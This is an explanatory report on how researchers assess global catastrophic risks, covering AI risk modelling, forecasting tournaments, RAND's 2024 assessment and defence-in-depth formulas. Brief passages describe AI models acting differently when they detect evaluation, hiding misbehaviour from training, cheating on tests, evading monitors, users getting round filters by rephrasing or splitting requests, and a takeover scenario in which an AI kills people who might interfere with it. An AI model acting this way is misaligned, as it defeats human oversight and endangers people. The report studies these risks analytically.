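### What remains unsolved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the main problems. They covered misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control.

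Validating a risk model may be the hardest part. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to compare a risk model with, and the aim is to prevent them. Researchers can still check parts of a model. For example, they could run a trial to measure how much AI helps novices with a task, then compare the result with the number used in the model. They can also vary each assumption to see which ones change the answer. Neither check would show that the estimate of total risk was correct.

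Experts also disagree about how to structure the models. One alternative to a simple chain of steps is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on several others. This lets researchers represent related capabilities, but it requires many more estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, could need 1,024 (2¹⁰) probabilities, and researchers would have to guess most of them. Workshop participants doubted that so much detail was worthwhile with such poor data.

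Most risk models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, whereas attackers and defenders both adapt. And no list of scenarios is complete, so a model's estimate of the total risk is likely to be too low. This underestimate matters more to a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release than to someone comparing two safeguards.

Where data are missing, modellers use expert judgement, and some have tried using AI models as simulated experts. This saves time, but using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, especially if they might produce different answers when they detect an evaluation.

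The workshop participants largely agreed that even within AI, the field will need several risk models rather than one. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, but if both ranked the same three safeguards in the same order, that ranking would help a government choose among the safeguards. The National Academies similarly concluded that comparing options for reducing the risk of nuclear war is often easier than estimating the overall risk.

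### Tools for reducing the risk

Machine-learning researchers lead the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some examine models' internal workings for signs of dangerous behaviour, while others use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes alignment as an open scientific problem. Penalising a model for visible misbehaviour during training may teach it to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models on whether their chains of thought look acceptable.

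Safeguards come mainly from computer security. Developers can block dangerous requests, monitor agents and limit which systems they can reach. These measures can help even if alignment fails. However, users sometimes get around a filter by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model.

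Risk analysts and company managers use capability thresholds to decide when to add stronger safeguards or pause. Twelve companies published or updated plans based on such thresholds in 2025. A threshold gives a company a reason to act before harm occurs, but Jackson and colleagues find most thresholds too vague to enforce consistently. For instance, companies refer to "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to make a biological weapon without saying how much is meaningful. A precise threshold also needs a reliable test. A threshold of 100 hours would lie between the second and third of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so whether the model had crossed it would depend on the scoring rule.

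Outside auditors need technical skill, independence and access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The workshop participants wanted a clearer separation, with no organisation auditing a company to which it also provides services.

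Lawyers and legislators can make some of these practices compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below a global catastrophe, so a company could comply without considering human extinction separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and experts have not agreed on a definition. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based specialists which measures look most promising, because it was still uncertain how effective the options were.

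International agreements require diplomats as well as technical experts. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers made voluntary commitments. A binding treaty would need a way to check compliance. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but an agreement limiting what AI models can do would depend on tests that a model might recognise or cheat on.

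### A technical or an institutional problem

On one view, AI risk is mainly a technical problem. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced model will do what its developers intend, and passing a law would not supply that knowledge. If researchers could reliably detect concealed behaviour inside a model, they could answer questions that evaluators and regulators currently can't. This view is most persuasive for loss of control, because good intentions and strict rules may fail if the system does not behave as expected.

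The other view is that the main problem is institutional. Developers already know how to give agents fewer permissions and keep them out of critical systems, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that competition can discourage them from using safeguards that are costly or slow. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep information from outsiders. Better alignment would not necessarily prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to start a pandemic.

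The two sides disagree partly about what would happen if researchers found a reliable alignment method. If it were cheap and made products better, most companies would probably adopt it without much pressure. If it delayed a release by a year, some might not, and governments would have to require it. Governments could in principle avoid the risk without such a method by stopping development at a dangerous threshold, but they would still need technical work to develop tests that show when a model has reached it.

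Lawyers cannot write an enforceable capability threshold without a measurement from evaluators, and evaluators may need the law to obtain the evidence for that measurement. METR points out that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because this would require deep access to a company's internal systems. A machine-learning researcher can design the necessary test, but someone has to secure the right to run it. Kuhlemann classes AI among the risks for which it is easy to say which disciplines should study them. That may be true of training a model, but it is less true of setting an enforceable threshold.

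## Measuring every risk on one probability scale

Asteroid researchers report return periods, biosafety researchers report risks per laboratory-year, and AI evaluators report time horizons. Funders with limited budgets still have to compare these risks. The best argument for a single methodology is that if funders compare them openly on a common scale, other people can check the result.

The usual scale is expected loss, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. Suppose one risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of killing 8 billion people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 40 million. The expected losses are 8 million and 4 million deaths, so the rarer catastrophe is the larger risk. The calculation is the same whether the probability came from counting impact craters or from asking experts, which makes it easy to apply to every risk but also hides differences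 in the evidence.

### Integrated assessment

In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) propose assessing all the risks in one study. Analysts would ask what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. Baum and Barrett call this work inherently interdisciplinary because it combines several lines of research. Their proposal is a single framework of the weak kind described earlier, which allows many methods.

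Severity is the hardest part to measure. Baum and Barrett count all the welfare that humanity would lose over the long run, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If there is any chance that humanity's future could be infinitely valuable, the expected loss from every existential risk is infinite, and the scale can no longer rank them. They avoid this problem by comparing actions instead of losses:

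cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X / C

Here P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, C is the action's cost and X is the severity of the catastrophe. If X is the same for every action, it cancels out when a funder compares two of them. If two projects cost the same, one that lowers the probability by 2 in a million is twice as good as one that lowers it by 1 in a million, however much the future is worth.

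The cancellation works only if all global catastrophes are equally bad, which Baum and Barrett acknowledge is a simplification. They argue that the death of 99 per cent of humanity might be nearly as bad as extinction, because the remaining 1 per cent might not recover. But a catastrophe followed by a quick recovery would do far less harm, even though it would have the same X in the formula.

Choosing actions on a limited budget is a knapsack problem, the mathematical problem of packing the most value into a fixed space. Suppose a funder has $100 million. Project A costs $60 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 in a million. Projects B and C each cost $50 million and lower it by 5.5 in a million. Project A reduces the risk most per dollar, but a funder who funds it can't afford either of the others. B and C together use the whole budget and lower the probability by 11 in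 a million.

The arithmetic is simple once the probabilities are known, but the evidence for them varies greatly. Baum and Barrett describe asteroid impact as perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk. By contrast, nobody has built an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, so they use a fault tree to set out the conditions for a catastrophic takeover by one. The system must have the capacity to take over, which requires that superintelligence is physically possible, that an early AI begins improving itself, and that containment fails. It must also use that capacity harmfully, which happens only if its designers fail to give it safe goals, it does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

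Baum and Barrett think the tree helps analysts set out their assumptions, but they expect the numbers to be uncertain. The same formula would still use a value of P₀ for each of the two hazards.

### What better information would be worth

A funder who doubts the numbers can pay for research before choosing a project. The value of information is the most this research would be worth, given how much it might improve the choice. Barrett's (2017) paper on global catastrophic risk (GCR), *Value of GCR Information*, estimates it for a simplified example with two projects.

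One project would track near-Earth objects and deflect any on course to hit the Earth. It would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The other would store a year's food for 7 billion people at about 70 cents per person per day, or $1.8 trillion in total. Barrett assumes that each project would cut the risks it affects by between 10 and 90 per cent, or half on average. The averages in the table follow from the ranges he assumed for each risk.

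| Hazard | Average chance of a global catastrophe per year | Projects that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bright near-Earth objects not yet found | 1 in 1.7 million | Tracking, food |
| Dark comets that ordinary telescopes miss | 1 in 130,000 | Food |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 2,700 | Food |

Dividing each project's average risk reduction by its cost gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar for tracking and 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for food, so food is about two and a half times as cost-effective. If Barrett leaves nuclear war out, the figure for food falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and tracking is about 20 times as cost-effective. Specialists who considered only objects from space would therefore choose tracking, even though food is the better choice for a funder who considers all three hazards. Four separate institutes, one for each risk, could easily miss a result like this.

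The result also depends heavily on the annual probability of a nuclear catastrophe, the least certain number in the table. If it were 1 in 7,600 instead of 1 in 2,700, the two projects would be equally cost-effective. X cancels only if a nuclear catastrophe and a large impact do equal lasting harm, and the projects would also tie if the nuclear catastrophe did only 36 per cent as much. Barrett calls his nuclear estimate "extremely simple". The fault tree he published with colleagues in 2013 gave a median risk of inadvertent nuclear war nine times the highest value he allows here, though not every such war would be a global catastrophe.

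By contrast, newer asteroid data would not change either ranking, although they would cut the value of tracking to about a third. Barrett assumed that 15 per cent of large bright objects were still undiscovered, whereas NASA's 2025 counts imply about 5 per cent.

To calculate the value of information, Barrett asks how much a funder could pay for research before the whole package, research included, became no more cost-effective than the best project available without it:

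w = C_before × (R_after / R_before) − C_after

In this formula, w is the most the research is worth, C is the cost of the best project, and R is how much that project lowers the probability of catastrophe, with C and R judged either before or after the research. Suppose the best project at first seems to be one that costs $10 million and lowers the probability by 1 in a million. After the research, the best project is one that costs $20 million and lowers it by 3 in a million. The research was worth up to 10 × 3 − 20, or $10 million. If it cost that much, the total would be $30 million for a reduction of 3 in a million, which is the same rate as the first project.

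Barrett ran this calculation over 10,000 simulated combinations of his assumptions. Perfect information was worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. These are upper limits on the value of research, since real research never removes all uncertainty. $2 billion is about a thousandth of the cost of the food stockpile, so it would make sense to study the risks before buying the food. These illustrative numbers are too rough to guide spending, but a funder can use the method to see which uncertainties are worth paying to reduce.

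### One tournament for every risk

Integrated assessment needs a probability for every risk. The simplest way to get these probabilities is to ask the same people about all the risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran this way from June to October 2022, is the closest anyone has come to applying one method to every risk.

The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events, and 89 experts, many of them specialists in a particular risk. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, exchanged arguments, and could revise their forecasts. Because nobody can be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers tested other rewards, including bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what other participants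 would say.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Readers discussing the announcement quoted some results for individual risks and compared them with the philosopher Toby Ord's guesses in his book *The Precipice*.

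| Risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Both columns put AI first, but they reverse the order of the other two risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought an engineered pathogen 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His category includes outcomes that people survive, which should if anything narrow the gap in his column, because a nuclear war seems more likely to leave survivors who never recover than to kill everyone. The difference in definitions therefore doesn't explain the reversal. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55 per cent, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.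 A funder choosing between pandemic and nuclear projects would set opposite priorities depending on which column they used, even though both use the same scale.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The format may partly explain this. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which feedback often took more than a week. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Those most concerned put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

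The experts may also be unrepresentative of their fields. One reader noted that 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Another quoted the tournament report as saying that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already worry about existential risk may be more willing to spend months forecasting it.

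The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

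Participants who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. Their estimates may therefore be useful for ranking risks, because someone who overestimates every risk tenfold still puts them in the right order. That consistency would not help where groups disagree about the order, as the superforecasters and Ord do.

### How accurate the forecasters were

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. Most were about technology, including AI test scores and the cost of clean hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed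 to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. One of these outcomes was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

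These results give some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems and how much damage a failure would do. Across all 38 questions, the institute found no relationship between a participant's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

Waiting would not help much either. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving to 2100, and the median expert gave it 94 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this subject offers slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. More questions, including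 some on AI and nuclear weapons, will be settled in 2030, which will at least show whether accuracy over two years carries over to eight.

### Ten methods compared

Beard and colleagues collected claims about the probability of existential hazards and compared ten methods that researchers had used or could use to make such claims. They rated each method on rigour (how well it uses evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easy it is for a small research group to use), and utility (how useful its results are for policy and communication).

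| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
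| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method in the table has at least one low or very low rating. These are the reviewers' informal judgements, and another panel might change several of them, but they make it hard to argue that any one method should replace the rest.

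The most general method is an analytical one, the "doomsday argument", which treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. A random draw has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the first 5 per cent, so we should be 95 per cent confident that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times the number born so far. The argument needs no information about asteroids, viruses or weapons to limit how long a large population can last. But different versions give very different answers, from less than a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction in the next 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance in the next century. None of them helps a funder choose between telescopes and vaccines, because they estimate only the total risk of extinction.

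Subjective opinion was the most common basis for the estimates. Of 66 sources, 45 per cent relied at least partly on opinions given without direct reference to a specific model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Researchers have since built more detailed models of AI risk, but these still rely on experts to supply many of the numbers.

Combining experts' estimates creates a further problem, because the result can depend on how the survey divides up the question. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone will build superintelligence at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90, 10 and 50 per cent, in the same order. Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 9, 5 and 45 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

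Another way to combine opinions is to give more weight to people who have answered similar questions well, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters became much less accurate when predicting more than a year ahead. Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of an event, cannot pay the winners of a bet on extinction. Organisers could instead run markets on related events, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit.

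Beard and colleagues found that researchers mostly choose a method according to the hazard they study. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from past impacts, for example, and epidemiologists can adapt existing pandemic models. Beard and colleagues think researchers could use most of the methods much more widely, and should choose them based more on their team's resources and the purpose of the result. They particularly want researchers to make more use of structured elicitation, in which experts exchange reasons and revise their estimates through procedures such as Delphi and IDEA. These recommendations support the weak claim for a shared methodology, since the same standards for choosing and judging methods could apply to every risk.

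### Baum's reply

The economist's habit of comparing probabilities can obscure differences in severity, which was one of three points Baum made in his reply to the review. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), his summary of the reply for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says that an estimate has to cover both the chance of an event and the chance that its harm passes some threshold. With a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war, the annual existential risk would be 1 in 10,000 if one such war in a hundred were unrecoverable, and 1 in 200 if half were. Estimates that use different thresholds should not be ranked together, and the claims in the review covered outcomes ranging from human extinction to lesser catastrophes.

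His second point, about cost, was that methods scoring well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to score badly on accessibility. In the table above, Bayesian networks, large-scale models and structured elicitation all follow this pattern. A funder who wants good estimates for every risk will therefore have to pay for them, because applying a cheap method to everything will rank all the risks but use poor estimates to do so.

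Baum argued that analysts don't always need a probability, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers may also learn more from the analysis than from the number it produces. For example, Baum and Barrett cite Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that his efforts to reduce nuclear risk were influenced by research on nuclear winter, which described the consequences of a war rather than its probability. But nearly every action has a cost, so Baum's argument does not solve the budget problem. It works best for cheap precautions and for safeguards that help against several risks at once.

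Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that better methods are usually harder to use, but replied that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. For example, the review said that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training, and that writing down the reasons for an estimate takes little effort. Beard and colleagues also pointed out that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can involve value judgements. Someone has to decide which losses count before analysts can calculate the chance of passing a severity threshold.

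### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They separate the two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is not. A scientific report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

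Suppose a report finds a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, or 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The reader could make the original calculation ten times more precise and the answer would hardly change.

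A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate could be higher. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on calculating doses correctly, studies suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

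Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For an asteroid, the theory is the physics of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out the path. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of at least one flaw is about 3 in 1,000. Even a very simple calculation error can matter. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

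A flaw in an argument could make the true risk lower or higher than reported, but a reported probability of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it and a great deal above. No argument is certain, so some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe in the example falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. As with safeguards in a nuclear warning system, this works only if the arguments don't share a weakness, such as the same mistaken theory.

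The formula affects some estimates far more than others. Fouchier's highest estimate for a pandemic from his laboratory was 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year. Suppose his argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and, if it is, the risk is 10⁻⁴, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁶, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

The same 1 per cent doubt barely changes the asteroid estimate. The chance of a 3-kilometre impact this century was about 1 in 1.8 million, allowing for the objects astronomers have already found. If that allowance were completely wrong, the risk would be the average rate of 1 in 100,000. Including a 1 per cent chance of this raises the estimate only to about 1 in 1.5 million. Craters and other evidence limit how high the risk could be if the survey were mistaken, whereas Fouchier had no comparable evidence. High estimates are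 also fairly robust. Hellman's 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war would rise only to 1.02 per cent after allowing a 1 per cent chance that the true figure was 3 per cent.

### Ranking numbers of different quality

Some rankings would hold even if the estimates were far off. The AI sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent by 2100 is about 2,000 times the chance of a 3-kilometre impact this century, and most such impacts might not be existential catastrophes. The sceptics would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the order. That seems unlikely, though in the survey of the public, a change of wording alone moved people's estimates by more than that. The ranking of nuclear war against engineered pathogens is much less secure, since informed people have already reversed it.

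Ranking risks is also different from ranking projects. Asteroid impact may be the least probable risk on a list, but when Barrett left nuclear war out of his example, asteroid tracking was a better purchase than food because it cost so much less. A funder needs to know how much the next project would reduce a risk, and for AI that reduction may be as uncertain as the risk itself.

Supporters of expected value can reasonably reply that if a funder has to choose today, and their best estimate is 1 per cent for each of two risks, it makes no difference that one estimate came from thousands of observations and the other from a survey. The difference in quality matters when the funder can wait, because research is more likely to change the weaker estimate. Barrett's calculation uses this difference. Analysts can show it by reporting confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental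 Panel on Climate Change does, so that "likely" describes an event and "high confidence" describes the evidence. Beard and colleagues recommend this practice, but are more wary of a proposal by the researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel to give the results of every method to one expert panel for a final judgement, because combining such different approaches could introduce bias and lose insights.

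The answer assumes that the funder has a best estimate. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes, so two reasonable people could put numbers a hundred times apart into the same formula. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that expected-value decisions are hard to justify then. RAND had evidence on all four of these risks for its 2024 assessment but declined to rank them by probability.

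## Shared questions, shared defences and interactions between risks

RAND's 2024 assessment applied the same questions to every risk, though it did not rank the risks by probability. It is therefore a practical test of the weak claim for a single methodology, which is that one framework can cover all the risks while allowing many methods. This claim is worth making only if the shared framework reveals something that separate studies of each hazard would miss.

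### Six hazards, one set of questions

A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. They asked RAND to do the assessment, and Willis and colleagues at RAND covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, severe climate change and supervolcanoes.

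Twelve of the 19 authors worked on particular hazards, from one person on asteroids to three on supervolcanoes. The other seven worked on themes that apply to all the hazards, and nobody did both. The work is mostly multidisciplinary, because specialists reviewed the literature on their own hazard, but they all had to follow the same outline. For each hazard, they described how a catastrophe could happen, what it would do, how good the evidence was, how the risk might change in the next decade and what people could do about it.

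They sorted the consequences into four kinds:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
- ecosystem instability, or damage to the natural systems that people depend on
- societal instability, or disruption to economies and governments
- reduced human capability, such as the loss of health or of control over one's surroundings

Willis and colleagues did not want to rely on death counts alone, because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still leave no working government. They also wanted people with different moral views to be able to use the assessment. A utilitarian who counts future lives and someone who puts today's most vulnerable people first would weigh the four kinds of harm differently, but both could start from the same description of them.

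The common outline also showed that, whichever hazard they study, researchers know too little about the long-term outcome of a disaster, which is what separates a global catastrophic risk from an existential one. Willis and colleagues have high confidence only that people can recover from a non-catastrophic event and that extinction is permanent. They have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence in their other judgements about long-term outcomes, including how a catastrophe might lead indirectly to the collapse of civilisation. This low confidence reflects a lack of knowledge and does not mean that collapse is unlikely.

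### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities their main result. One is that the evidence is sparse. AI has no record of catastrophes, supereruptions are rare and mostly prehistoric, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. For very new risks, the authors doubt that even structured expert elicitation would help much.

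Their other reason is that the hazards arise from different processes, which researchers know about from different kinds of evidence. They write that a comparison based mainly on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They still give numbers where they can. For example, they put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, a return period of about 15,000 years, and the chance of more than 4°C of global warming at less than 1 per cent, but they give no comparable figure for AI.

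They offer storylines instead of a ranking. A storyline is an account of how events could lead from a cause to a catastrophe, and it shows which steps scientists understand and where someone could intervene. The authors then list ways to make each hazard less likely, interrupt the process, reduce the damage and help people recover. Planners can learn from two gaps in this list without knowing how likely each risk is. The authors know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so governments can only prepare for its effects. For AI, they mark recovery as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

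They also drew a chart that plots the quality of the evidence against how far the consequences would spread. It splits the six hazards into 13 entries, separating, for example, small asteroids from large ones and natural pandemics from deliberate ones. An entry's position affects who should manage the risk and how. FEMA could extend its evacuation plans to small asteroids, which would do regional damage that scientists understand well. For hazards that are global or poorly understood, governments would need new institutions and plans that work tolerably well in many scenarios.

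A funder can't use this approach to divide a budget. The authors placed the entries on the chart by judgement, and an entry's position doesn't indicate how likely the event is. They recommend developing plans for risks whose assessments have adequate evidence, which on its own would favour asteroids over AI even if AI were by far the larger risk. They are aware of this danger and also recommend that governments adapt their planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove. But they have no method for deciding how much money each kind of planning should get.

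Avoiding probabilities also makes it harder to check their main finding, that global catastrophic risk as a whole is increasing. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant and the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall, while climate change, nuclear war and pandemics become more dangerous. Whether the total rises depends on the sizes of these changes. The conclusion is plausible because the asteroid risk is already so small, but the authors say it is unclear how much the pandemic risk is rising, since vaccines and detection are improving too.

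People who need a simpler comparison will make their own. In *Global Existential Risks*, for instance, the political scientist Roger Pielke put a table summarising his reading of the six assessments before RAND's full table. Readers who turn such summaries into a ranking have to guess the missing probabilities, and may not write down their guesses where others can criticise them.

### Classifying risks by what fails

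RAND began with a list of hazards and asked what each could do, whereas *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) began with what people need to survive.

A large asteroid impact shows how the three questions of why nobody prevents the disaster, how the damage spreads and what fails fit together. Prevention fails because nobody deflects the asteroid. The impact throws up dust, which spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin harvests, so the critical system that fails is the food supply. Other critical systems include human cells and organs, ecosystems, hospitals and water supplies. Damage can also spread through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, or through networks people have built, such as air travel.

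Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios onto these systems and ways of spreading. They found that asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear wars could all reduce sunlight enough to cause mass starvation. A shared framework should reveal such overlaps. Specialists in asteroid orbits and nuclear deterrence, working separately, might never ask whether the same food plan would help with both hazards.

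The classification can also separate catastrophes that look alike. A pandemic caused by a government's neglect of animal diseases and one caused by a laboratory accident could damage the same system and spread in the same way, but preventing them requires different measures. Some failures have little to do with the hazard. Before the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, a conflict of interest that an engineer's model of the reactor would not have included.

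The framework is more useful for finding shared defences than for judging them. Avin and colleagues point out that a measure does not deserve priority just because it applies to several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. They left failures of prevention out of their table because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. They also accept that even a complete search of the table could miss a catastrophe nobody had thought of.

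### Multiplying three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, turn the scheme of prevention, response and resilience into a formula:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that a particular risk causes human extinction in a given period, and c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. If one begins, g is the chance that the response fails and the catastrophe becomes global. If that happens, e is the chance that resilience fails too and humanity dies out.

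Suppose that for some kind of pandemic this century, c is 20 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent. The probability of extinction, p, is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. One project would lower c from 20 to 15 per cent. Another, at the same cost, would lower e from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The first change is ten times as large in percentage points, but it reduces p only to about 1 in 6,700, while the second reduces it to 1 in 10,000.

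Halving any of the three numbers halves p, so a funder should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the impact would affect the whole planet almost at once. Money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid beforehand or feeding people afterwards. If all three layers can be improved, the cheapest improvements to any one will eventually run out, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all three.

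Two people who disagree about whether to fund vaccines or shelters can use the formula to find out which number they disagree about, so it offers more than permission to use whatever method suits the risk. It does not settle how to divide money between pandemics and asteroids, a question that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open. It also covers only extinction, so it leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive.

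Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify how each layer might fail. The table puts their five examples into plainer words.

| Scenario | Why prevention fails | Why the response fails | Why nobody survives in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | They intend the harm | It spreads in many steps | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid impact blocks sunlight | The cause is natural | The damage is global at once | People cannot grow food |
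| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | It is an accident | A few people can do vast damage | People cannot grow food |
| A conventional war becomes nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | States are in conflict | A few people can do vast damage | Survivors lack the means to withstand a later disaster |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people who might interfere with it | Nobody foresees the harm | One advance has a vast effect | The system seeks out survivors |

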